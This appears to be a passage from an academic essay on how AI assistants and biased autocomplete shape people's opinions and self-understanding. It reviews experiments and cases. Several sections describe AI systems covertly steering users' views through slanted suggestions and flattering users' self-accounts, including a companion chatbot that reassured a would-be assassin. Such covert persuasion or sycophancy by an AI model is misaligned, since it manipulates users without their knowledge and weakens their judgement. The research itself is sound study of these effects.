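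Sometimes none of the available readings fits. Miranda Fricker calls one form of this hermeneutical injustice. *Are you gaslighting me?* quotes a definition in which it occurs when "a gap in collective interpretive resources" puts people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their social experiences. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what he had done and gave personal reasons for leaving. The women who took up her case found they had similar stories and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

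One could argue that generative AI adds to this injustice. Language models favour common interpretations, and their training text often omits or misdescribes the experiences of marginalised people. Users tend to see the output as neutral. The assistant will therefore steer people whose experiences are poorly understood towards the standard account, making it harder for them to find a better one.

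Osler makes a version of this argument. She cites Safiya Noble's work on prejudice in search engines, and a study that found toxic stereotypes about ethnic groups, nationalities and genders in language models. This research supports the claim about bias, but it doesn't show that the bias changes the stories people tell about their own lives.

The premise about common interpretations also needs qualifying. Someone who writes in the vocabulary of a patients' forum will probably get replies in that vocabulary, and models have learned many concepts that a user's family and doctor have never heard of. Osler herself notes that symptom-tracking apps have helped women and their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a painful condition that doctors often miss. A chatbot might likewise give an isolated person the right word years before anyone else did. But this will mainly help people who can already partly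 describe what is wrong. Someone who writes only that she is exhausted and dreads going to work will probably get an answer about burnout, even if the real cause is sexual harassment, as it was for Wood.

The argument is stronger for concepts that nobody has yet. Wood's supporters couldn't look up "sexual harassment". They arrived at the concept by noticing that ordinary descriptions of their experiences were inadequate in the same way for all of them. If each woman had first talked privately to an assistant and come away with a serviceable explanation, such as stress or a difficult boss, she might have had less reason to compare notes with the others. The assistant could have helped each woman somewhat and still slowed the discovery they made together. This is conjecture, but it places the possible injustice where Fricker's definition does, in the concepts that people share.

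### The case for tools as part of the mind

The arguments so far treat the person and the machine as separate, a division that Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned in "The Extended Mind" in 1998. In their thought experiment, as retold in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers where it is. Otto, who has a memory impairment, finds the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They base this on what they call the parity principle. *From computers to cultivation* explains that, under this principle, an external resource that does the same job as part of a brain counts as part of the cognitive system while it does that job.

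In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other things. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, he says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI.

This is a serious challenge when applied to self-interpretation. Words occur to the man without his choosing them, and he uses some and drops the rest. If those words can be his, it looks like prejudice to deny that words on a screen he has used every day for years can be his too. Taking the assistant away might even be more like injuring him than freeing him from an influence.

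Richard Heersmink makes a similar case for life stories. People already rely on photographs, souvenirs and relatives for the memories behind these stories, and Heersmink thinks this lets them remember their past "in a more reliable and detailed manner".

Anna Bortolan describes how stored stories might help people with depression. Depressed people tend to give bad events personal, sweeping and permanent explanations. Someone who loses a game may conclude that he is bad at everything and always will be. His stories become repetitive and leave out whatever doesn't fit. Suppose a social media site then shows him an old post about his graduation, with his friends' congratulations. The post is evidence against his story that he is bad at everything, and he wrote it when he could see more of his life. Bortolan accepts that a depressed person may interpret the memory gloomily too, but she thinks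 the cheerful presentation and the friends' replies make that less likely. She also stresses that users largely decide what goes into the archive.

Osler replies that Bortolan underestimates how much the platforms shape what people see. A better archive also doesn't always help its owner. Someone with years of diaries from a period of depression may find it harder to start thinking of herself as happy.

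Bortolan's examples are strongest where the user wrote or chose the record. They support an assistant that finds what the man wrote about his sister in April and shows it to him unchanged, including the cheerful parts. They give much less support to an assistant that writes him a new, more hopeful version.

Otto, too, wrote the address down himself after accepting it. Clark and Chalmers list this among the features that make it his belief, though they aren't sure that it is essential. He has neither written nor accepted a suggestion that he is reading for the first time. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title phrase for such cases, which fall between intending something and extending one's mind with a tool. Its examples are drawing and writing, and the risks it considers include alienation and an imbalance of generative power.

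*Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking. This is plainly true of someone using a notebook, but less obviously true when someone accepts a whole suggested message with one tap.

Other philosophers hold that tools support thinking but are not literally parts of the mind, a position that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition. Which side is right matters little here, because memory is part of anyone's mind and still misleads people. Making the assistant part of the man's mind likewise wouldn't make its readings true or well considered.

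### An assistant and a friend who finishes one's sentences

A friend who finishes the man's sentences also selects, connects and colours. What makes her different from an assistant?

Unlike a human co-author, an AI assistant usually belongs to a company. Osler describes Robert Clowes's version of Otto, who uses an app instead of the notebook. When the company introduces a subscription, the free version starts recommending tourist attractions instead of the places he had saved. If the app was part of his mind, the company has edited his mind without asking him. The extended mind thesis therefore gives us more reason to worry about who owns these tools. Osler also points out that a feed that encourages someone to see herself as a gym enthusiast can then be used to sell her leggings. According to New Scientist, Clark worries instead that power cuts or cyberattacks could make such services unavailable.

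But a friend who has never liked the sister also has an interest in how the story comes out, and therapists charge for their time. An assistant running on the man's own laptop could still tell him he was hurt when he wasn't. Commercial ownership gives the owner a motive and the means to steer him, which may justify regulation, but it can't explain why an interpretation is bad.

Unlike the friend, an assistant serves millions of people at once. Osler fears that digital platforms will make people's stories more alike. Religions and self-help books have had a similar reach, but the reader of a self-help book can see that it wasn't written about her. An assistant's reply mentions the sofa and the sister, so the man may not suspect that thousands of others have read nearly the same thing. Still, the fact that others received the same interpretation doesn't make it less true of him. If uniformity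 does harm, it mostly harms the stock of interpretations people share, as in the conjecture about Wood's supporters.

The friend has also shared some of his life. She may know that his sister teases everyone she is fond of, which he left out or never noticed, while the assistant knows mostly what he has typed. Its suggestions can still be worth considering, since a stranger on a train can hit on the right word and many therapists never meet the relatives they hear about. But he shouldn't treat its agreement as confirmation. If his friend agrees that the remark was cruel, her judgement rests partly on separate evidence, whereas he learns little from the assistant's agreement except that his account sounds convincing.

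Osler worries that AI assistants mostly accommodate users rather than disagree with them, which gives users too much control over their own stories. By choosing what to disclose and rewording his prompts, a person can get an assistant to confirm his preferred account of himself, and the confirmation will feel as though someone else had reached the same view.

Her example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II and was arrested there. He believed that he was a trained assassin, and Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika, had reassured him about his abilities. He was later found to have psychosis, so the case doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed, but most friends would have objected. Friends flatter people too, and companies could train assistants to do it less. Records of real conversations can show how often assistants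 validate what users tell them. The assistant's tendency to agree and its lack of independent evidence seem the most important differences from a friend, because together they deprive the user of a check on his story while he still appears to have one.

People can defer to a chatbot and control it in the same conversation, and both are causes for concern. Suppose a man complains about a remark his sister made. The assistant takes his side and says that she "crossed a boundary" and that this is part of "a pattern". The story feels like his own because he chose its direction. But his complaint about one remark has become an accusation about her character, which he never had to defend because the assistant agreed with him throughout.

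## Experiments on autocomplete and opinion

Experiments on public issues suggest that the grey words after "my sister's visit" may influence the man even if he ignores them and types his own. In these experiments, researchers rig an autocomplete tool to favour one side of a question, let a randomly chosen group write with it, and then ask all participants what they think about the question.

### An assistant with a view on social media

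Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For one group, the software added a hidden instruction for the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad. In early tests the model had drifted towards agreeing with writers who argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

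Five hundred other people then judged the sentences. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes, which was more than enough time to write five sentences.

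In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The two assistants shifted survey opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. They shifted the opinions expressed in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much, as one would expect if people accept phrases they don't fully agree with.

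Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most people also thought the assistant had not changed their argument.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

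In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third got no completions but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

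People who used the completions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided writers. On the scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so half a point is an eighth of the distance from no to yes. The list had a weaker effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier preprint of the study, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence.

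That conclusion is reasonable, but completions may simply be better than a list at getting people to read an argument. People can skim a list, whereas a completion appears when they are looking for their next words and continues the sentence they have just begun. To test whether writing with completions has any further effect, researchers would need a group that sees the same suggestions at the same moments but cannot accept them.

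The second experiment, with 1,097 people, addressed another weakness by asking for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could measure how far each person moved. The long gap helps because people who have just stated an opinion may hold on to it more firmly. *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* gives this reason for surveying students seven days before they wrote their essays. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied completions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, when someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," the assistant suggested text saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards the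 AI's position, and those who wrote without it did not.

As in 2023, people were mostly unaware of the assistant's influence. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, so interviews alone would not have revealed the effect.

### Why the warnings may have failed

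The researchers expected people to resist the influence once they knew about the bias. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and told others right after it. According to Dolan, neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who were not told. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

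Warnings have reduced how much chatbots change people's political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that tried to persuade them, about housing policy in one experiment and about one of fifteen political questions in another. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

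One explanation for the contrast is that people recognise a chatbot as someone else talking, so they can discount what it says, as they would with a salesman who they know wants something. A completion has no separate speaker, so once a writer has accepted it, or written her own sentence in reply, she has nothing obvious to discount. If this is right, the man would be better protected against an assistant that told him "you seem hurt" than against one that offered him "I felt hurt".

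But the two studies also used different warnings, topics and models, and failing to detect a reduction doesn't prove there was none. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues divided 1,097 people among at least four groups (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed), or about 275 each if there were four equal groups. With groups that size, they would probably have detected a warning that eliminated the effect, but they could easily have missed one that reduced it by a quarter. An experiment that gave the same warning to chatbot users and autocomplete users would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run one.

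Labels can also make people use an assistant less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people wrote stories with completions of up to ten words, and they relied on the AI less when it was framed with values. Relying on an assistant less may not protect people's opinions, though. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, about 30% of the people offered completions accepted none, and their opinions still shifted. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear at the same moment as the suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him.

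### What completions do to the text

Researchers found that autocomplete affected people's wording well before they studied its effects on opinions. In 2018, Kenneth Arnold and colleagues reported that people wrote more positively when a predictive keyboard's suggestions were more positive. In 2020, they reported that people wrote more predictable text when they had suggestions, which is unsurprising because language models tend to suggest probable words.

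Which completions are probable depends on whose writing the model learned from. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants wrote with completions from GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model no cultural instructions. Adding "Give American suggestions" hardly changed its behaviour, because it was already suggesting pizza, sushi and Christmas.

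To compare essays, the researchers turned each into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, where 1 means identical. Most of the change was in the Indian essays. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided essays and 83.5% of the time for those written with AI. The significance tests on the similarity scores probably overstate the certainty of the result, since they treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote them. But the program's lower accuracy also suggests that AI made the two groups' writing more alike, as do the essays themselves.

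One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about sweets, new clothes and gifts, and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Every detail in the second essay may be true, and there is no reason to think that the writer's family no longer worshipped at Diwali. Because participants described their own celebrations, the experiment comes closer to self-narrative than one about fracking does, but nobody later asked the writers what Diwali meant to them. Nearly the same proportion of Indians chose to write about Christmas without AI (3 of 24) as with it (5 of 36).

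Text written with a language model can also lose its point of view. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays about whether money buys happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on a language model were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by those without one. The experiment involved generating whole essays, which leaves the writer less to do than autocomplete does.

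Suggestions don't always change what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote stories with predictive text that nudged them towards or away from gender stereotypes. According to a summary in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), the stories kept their stereotypes even when the suggestions went against them. The suggestions were single words, and one word plausibly does less to redirect a plot than 24 words do to redirect an argument, although stereotypes may also be harder to change. The same summary mentions a German experiment in which students wrote peer reviews with an AI and showed no gender bias, but the AI's suggestions hadn't shown any either.

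*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how completions steer a writer. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying each session on screen. Writers described interrupting their own thinking to read the suggestions. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They tended to accept sentences they agreed with, or merely didn't disagree with, and then add examples from their own lives. One man had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media. He could reject suggestions but not control which ones appeared, and he ended up accepting criticisms of social media because "they weren't wrong".

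Suggestions also sometimes influenced people who rejected them. Some were annoyed by a sentence and wrote a rebuttal, so they still wrote about the assistant's topic. If the man with the sister deletes "I just need some space" and types that he doesn't need space at all, he has still started to treat the visit as a question of how close he wants to be to her, and he is no longer writing about the sofa.

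Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their results aren't an independent replication. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about 4 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when they counted only text that people had typed themselves. These figures somewhat overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what people had already written, and someone writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

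### Three explanations for the change of opinion

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to show why opinions changed. She named three possible explanations, all from older research on how writing something affects people's attitudes.

Cognitive dissonance is Leon Festinger's idea that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict, and change something to relieve the discomfort. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly opposes the meat industry and finds herself eating pork chops at a family dinner. Similarly, a woman who opposes standardised tests might notice she has just written a paragraph in favour of them, and soften her opposition. If dissonance explains the results, the people whose opinions shift should mainly be those who wrote something they disagreed with. They should feel some discomfort, and their opinions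 should shift more if they believe they could have written something else.

Psychologists usually test the last prediction by asking people to write an essay against their own view and giving only some of them a sense of choice. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* explains that the others can tell themselves they had to do it, so they have less to feel uncomfortable about. When researchers repeated this classic experiment in 39 laboratories, students with a choice were no more likely to change their attitude than students without one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Writing against their own view did shift students' attitudes compared with writing on a neutral subject. So writing does seem to change attitudes, but the standard evidence that dissonance is the cause is now weaker.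 Dissonance also fits badly with what the autocomplete users reported, because someone who finds the suggestions balanced and thinks they had no effect has apparently not noticed any conflict to resolve.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people partly learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do, so it can explain a change of opinion without assuming any discomfort. A man with no firm view on whether felons should vote reads over his essay, sees that it argues for letting them, and concludes that he must be in favour. This should happen most to people with weak or unclear opinions, and less when they can see that the words came from somewhere else, just as an observer wouldn't infer much about a person from a speech somebody else wrote. The theory resembles Carruthers's view that people know their own minds by interpreting themselves. Bem's theory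 can also apply to many participants who accepted no suggestions, provided that the assistant had biased the essays they typed themselves.

On the third explanation, biased scanning, the shift in opinion comes less from the essay than from the thinking that went into it. While writing, a person searches her memory for points on the side the assistant keeps bringing up, and those points come to mind first when she takes the survey a few minutes later. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed described something similar, saying that after a suggestion about the harms of social media "I started thinking less about the pros". If so, it shouldn't matter whether the writer accepts the suggestions as long as she thinks along their lines, and the shift should fade as other considerations come back to her.

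| Explanation | Who should move most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People who wrote against their own view | Having something else to blame for their discomfort |
| Self-perception | People with weak or unclear views | Seeing which words and ideas came from the assistant |
| Biased scanning | People who thought along the suggested lines, even if they accepted nothing | Thinking of points on the other side |

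A single experiment could test all three. Researchers would record people's opinions and, a few weeks later, have them write an essay with slanted completions. They would then randomly assign each person one of four short tasks before asking for their opinions again. One group would see their essay with the assistant's contributions highlighted, a second would list arguments for the other side, a third would be told that the lighting in the room makes many people uneasy, and a fourth would do a puzzle. Unaided writers would have to do the same tasks, because listing arguments can change a person's mind on its own. Whichever task brought people back towards their earlier opinions would point to the mechanism.

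Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tried a debriefing that was a little like the highlighting, and its failure is slight evidence against the self-perception explanation. But telling people that the suggestions were biased doesn't show them which of their sentences came from the suggestions.

The three explanations could all be partly right, and they may be too loosely stated for any experiment to be decisive. A defender of self-perception could say, for instance, that people still count a highlighted sentence as their own behaviour because they chose to keep it. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the leading theories of attitude change into working computer simulations, and had to settle many details that the original accounts had left open.

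What the man should do depends on which explanation is right. If it is biased scanning, he can protect himself by deliberately remembering the evening they cooked together. If it is self-perception, he would do better to check which sentences in the draft he wrote himself.

### How far the results reach

The researchers in these experiments built the bias in deliberately. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to see what such a tool could do, and a commercial keyboard has no hidden instruction to oppose the death penalty. But ordinary models also have leanings, as the pizza and sushi example shows. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked language models to improve posts on contested topics such as feminism and atheism. The models tended to shift the stance of the posts even when instructed to preserve their meaning. The direction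 of the shift correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts to be less favourable to it. Unplanned slants like these are probably weaker than the ones in the experiments, but they are harder to predict, and a company could have one in its product without knowing.

The finding about people who accepted no suggestions also needs careful interpretation. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but participants chose whether to use it. Those who accepted nothing might have been fast typists, confident writers or people who already disliked the AI's argument, so they are not comparable with the whole unaided group. This selection may even hide part of the effect, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it,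 which would make those who accepted nothing look further from its position than average. The earlier measurements in the second experiment help because researchers can compare each person's views before and after, but people who ignore suggestions may still be more or less inclined than others to change their minds. A cleaner test would disable the tab key for a random half of the writers, so that they could see suggestions but not accept them.

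Williams-Ceci and her colleagues asked for opinions soon after the writing, when biased scanning would be at its strongest, so they don't know how long the change lasts or what happens over weeks of use. The best evidence on longer periods comes from a study of chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

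That 0.49 is close to the half point that Williams-Ceci and her colleagues found for autocomplete. The topics and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that slanted completions can shift opinion about as much as an open argument when someone has to write an essay on the subject. In ordinary use the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw an argument about basic income, and Velez and colleagues estimate that those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. This shows how much an experiment can add to the effect just by choosing the topic. It doesn't show that months of biased autocomplete would be equally harmless, because the mentions were brief and appeared in the chatbot's replies rather than in the user's own sentences.

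The same researchers also paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. An assistant's effect on opinion can therefore outlast the conversation, at least when people have discussed the subject properly.

### From fracking to one's own life

A shift of half a point on fracking is a change of opinion, not yet a change in how someone understands their own life. Most people know about fracking only from what they have read or heard, so one more argument can be a large part of what they have to go on. The man was there for all four days of his sister's visit. If an assistant suggests that she was cold to him, he can compare that with his memory of the kitchen. The essay writers had no such memories to check a claim about the Eighth Amendment against. He will also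 live with his conclusion and perhaps act on it, which gives him more reason to care whether it is right.

But there are also reasons to expect completions to have more influence on self-understanding. According to self-perception theory, people rely on their own behaviour most when their feelings are unclear, and "off" is a very unclear feeling. Velez and colleagues found that people are protected in ordinary use because the topic hardly ever comes up. That would not help him much, because most days he writes to somebody about how he is, whereas he may go years without writing about basic income. The fracking results cannot show which of these considerations matters more.

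A few experiments come closer to the subject. Poddar and colleagues (2023) had 200 people introduce themselves to others with an assistant that favored suggestions about either their interests, their work or hospitality. According to the abstract, the results suggest that such an assistant may change which topics people choose when they talk about themselves. A person who introduces herself by her job because the software suggested it has changed her wording, but she may still think of herself mainly as a climber. Kadoma and colleagues had people write imaginary requests for promotion with either hesitant or self-assured completions. To study psychological ownership, they asked whether the writers felt included, in control and the owners of the text. They did not study whether writing a hesitant letter left people less sure of their abilities.

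The most suggestive result is a side effect in the 2023 experiment. Jakesch and colleagues worried that people might stick to opinions they had stated beforehand, so they waited until the end to ask what people had thought about social media before the task. The groups were random, so their average answers should have been about the same, but they differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant. Some people may have adjusted their answers to seem consistent, but others may have misremembered what they used to think, which would be a mistake in self-knowledge. The effect is small, and the researchers treated it as a flaw in their measurements. It also concerns a past opinion rather than a feeling or a motive. Other researchers have studied feelings and motives more directly, in work on choice blindness and on chatbots' effects on self-concept.

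## Experiments on being told what one feels or is like

If the assistant says outright, "You seem hurt," and the man answers that he supposes he is, he may have begun to feel hurt. He may also feel the same as before but have a new word for it. Or he may be agreeing to avoid contradicting the assistant, or something he said himself a minute ago. Psychologists have studied situations like this since the 1960s, at first with tape recorders and conjuring tricks. They have found it fairly easy to change what people say about themselves, but much harder to find out which of these has happened.

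### A heartbeat on tape

In 1966 Stuart Valins showed 60 male psychology students pictures of seminude women and played them what he said was their own heartbeat. The sound came from a tape that sped up or slowed down at some pictures and held steady at others. Valins told a comparison group that the same sounds were noise. The men who thought they were hearing their hearts gave the highest ratings when the beat sped up and the lowest when it held steady, according to *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies. Valins reported the same preferences when the men chose pictures to take home and when they ranked the pictures weeks later.

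Valins thought that a man who hears what he believes is his heart racing looks for a reason in the picture and finds one, such as the woman's smile. On this account, false information about his body leads him to a real liking, and he ends up with grounds for it. The idea is close to Bem's self-perception theory, except that the man infers his feelings from a heartbeat rather than from his behaviour.

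Five later experiments with similar pictures also found that a quickening heartbeat raised ratings compared with a steady one, though their results for a slowing beat differed. A quickening beat also made pictures of corpses and skin diseases seem more unpleasant. Fear has been harder to influence. Valins and Ray played people a calm heartbeat, supposedly their own, during slides of snakes, to make them less afraid. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, a partial replication, found no significant differences between the groups on any measure of fear. Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies they reviewed as good, and most of the samples had 30 to 60 people.

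It is also unclear whether the men had to believe anything about their hearts. In one experiment in the review, people who knew the sounds were unrelated to them but were told to listen still gave higher ratings when the sounds sped up. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, paired a rising tone with pictures of animals. People generally reacted more strongly to those pictures, whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. A sound that speeds up or rises may simply make people look more closely at whatever is in front of them. But Valins's comparison group, who took the sounds for noise, gave lower ratings than the men who believed they were hearing their own hearts, so belief probably plays some part.

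The students may have guessed what Valins wanted and tried to please him. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, tested this in four experiments, two of which tried 17 variations of the instructions, pictures and feedback. The usual effect appeared under many of the conditions. It also appeared when the feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had thought too short to search a picture for a cause. This counts against Valins's explanation, but the students could still have been trying to please the experimenter, since that wouldn't require time to search the picture.

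One experiment in the review comes closer to the man's situation because the researchers used words. Rohrmann and colleagues gave 60 men a public speaking task and told some of them that their bodies were aroused or calm, regardless of their actual state. Men who heard reassuring comments reported less anxiety than men who heard nothing, and men who heard that they were aroused reported more, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Heart rate did not follow the same pattern and changed most in the reassured group. If the comments had any effect, they seem to have changed what the men said without calming their bodies.

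In another study, false feedback did affect the body. Azevedo and colleagues had people prepare a speech while feeling a vibration 20% slower than their resting heart rate. These people reported less anxiety than a group without the vibration, and they also sweated less, which is hard to do just to please an experimenter. But a slow pulse on the skin may be soothing whatever the wearer believes about it.

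### Defending a choice one never made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 and misled people about what they had just done. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not chosen.

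People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* compares this with 16.9% in its own computerised version in Singapore. Those who missed a swap then explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. Johansson and Hall call the phenomenon choice blindness.

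The effect also occurs with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had people rate their agreement with moral principles and with positions on current controversies. A trick in the paper survey then reversed some of the statements, so that people's ratings supported the opposite view. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had rejected moments earlier.

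Other researchers have replicated the finding several times, but the detection rate varies widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes to their ratings. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents spoke up at once, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some may have been too polite to accuse an adult of a mistake, and others may have persuaded themselves in hindsight that they had noticed. If many really did notice, the low detection rates are partly due to politeness.

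Politeness can't explain everything. When researchers in the Singapore experiment asked about the faces again, people now tended to prefer the ones they had been led to think they chose and had given reasons for. The effect lasted minutes but was gone when the researchers tested them days or weeks later. Either their preferences briefly changed, or they were trying to be consistent with what they had just said. The short duration fits the second explanation, because people soon forget what they said about a stranger's face.

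An assistant that tells the man, "As you said, your sister's visits wear you out," is making a claim about what he said earlier, much like the claims in these experiments. Even if he never said it, he may explain why it is true. He may be more careful than someone judging photographs of strangers, because he has more at stake, but the adolescents were no better at noticing the swap when the choice was more relevant to them.

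### Stressed, or alert and engaged

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) studied the question using wearable sensors that measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Sweating shows that something has stirred a person up, but not whether it was pleasant, since people sweat from excitement as well as fear. The researchers showed 64 people the same kind of skin data in one of three ways: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation.

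Participants' beliefs about what they were feeling shifted significantly with the label. They described how they had tried to test the system's output, but some still overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many likewise expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively.

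This reasoning makes some sense. A sensor detects something that people can hardly feel, and there is no obvious reason for its readings to be biased in their favor. The participants' mistake was to trust it not only to measure their sweat but also to show what the sweat meant. The data could fit either label, so whoever wrote the display chose the word "stressed". Even the measurements may be less reliable than people assume. *A Critique of Electrodermal Activity Practices at CHI* (2021), a review of studies presented at the main conference on human-computer interaction, found severe problems at every stage of research that used skin conductance.

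A participant who says that she overrode her own judgement must have had one that disagreed with the display. The label changed her final answer, but nothing shows that it changed her feeling. In Moran's terms, she accepted an attribution. For participants who had no clear view beforehand, the label may also have changed the feeling. Someone who is vaguely keyed up and reads that she is stressed may start to look for something to be stressed about, much as Valins supposed his students did with the pictures. To test whether a label changes the feeling or only the answer, researchers could show people the label and later measure something that stress would affect, such as how long they persist at a dull puzzle.

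Repeating the experiment with current systems would be useful, but recent work has mostly had other aims. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) designed a tool called EmotionStream that logs a person's emotions automatically from their face and also asks them to report what they feel, so that neither account replaces the other. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Day for about a month. One participant, whose mother had cancer, said, "It throws what it thinks is likely your feelings," and added that they tried to understand other people the same way. At the end, the researchers showed all the participants the psychological profiles that the software had kept on them. Some felt empowered, while others became disenchanted. The study had no comparison group or record of what people felt beforehand, so it can't show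 whether the chatbot's guesses changed their feelings.

A chatbot has no sensor and relies only on what the person types. People may defer to it anyway, as Osler suggests, but they can also answer it back, which they can't do with a graph. Hollis's results are not enough to predict whether deference or the ability to answer back will matter more.

### Talking about oneself with GPT-4o

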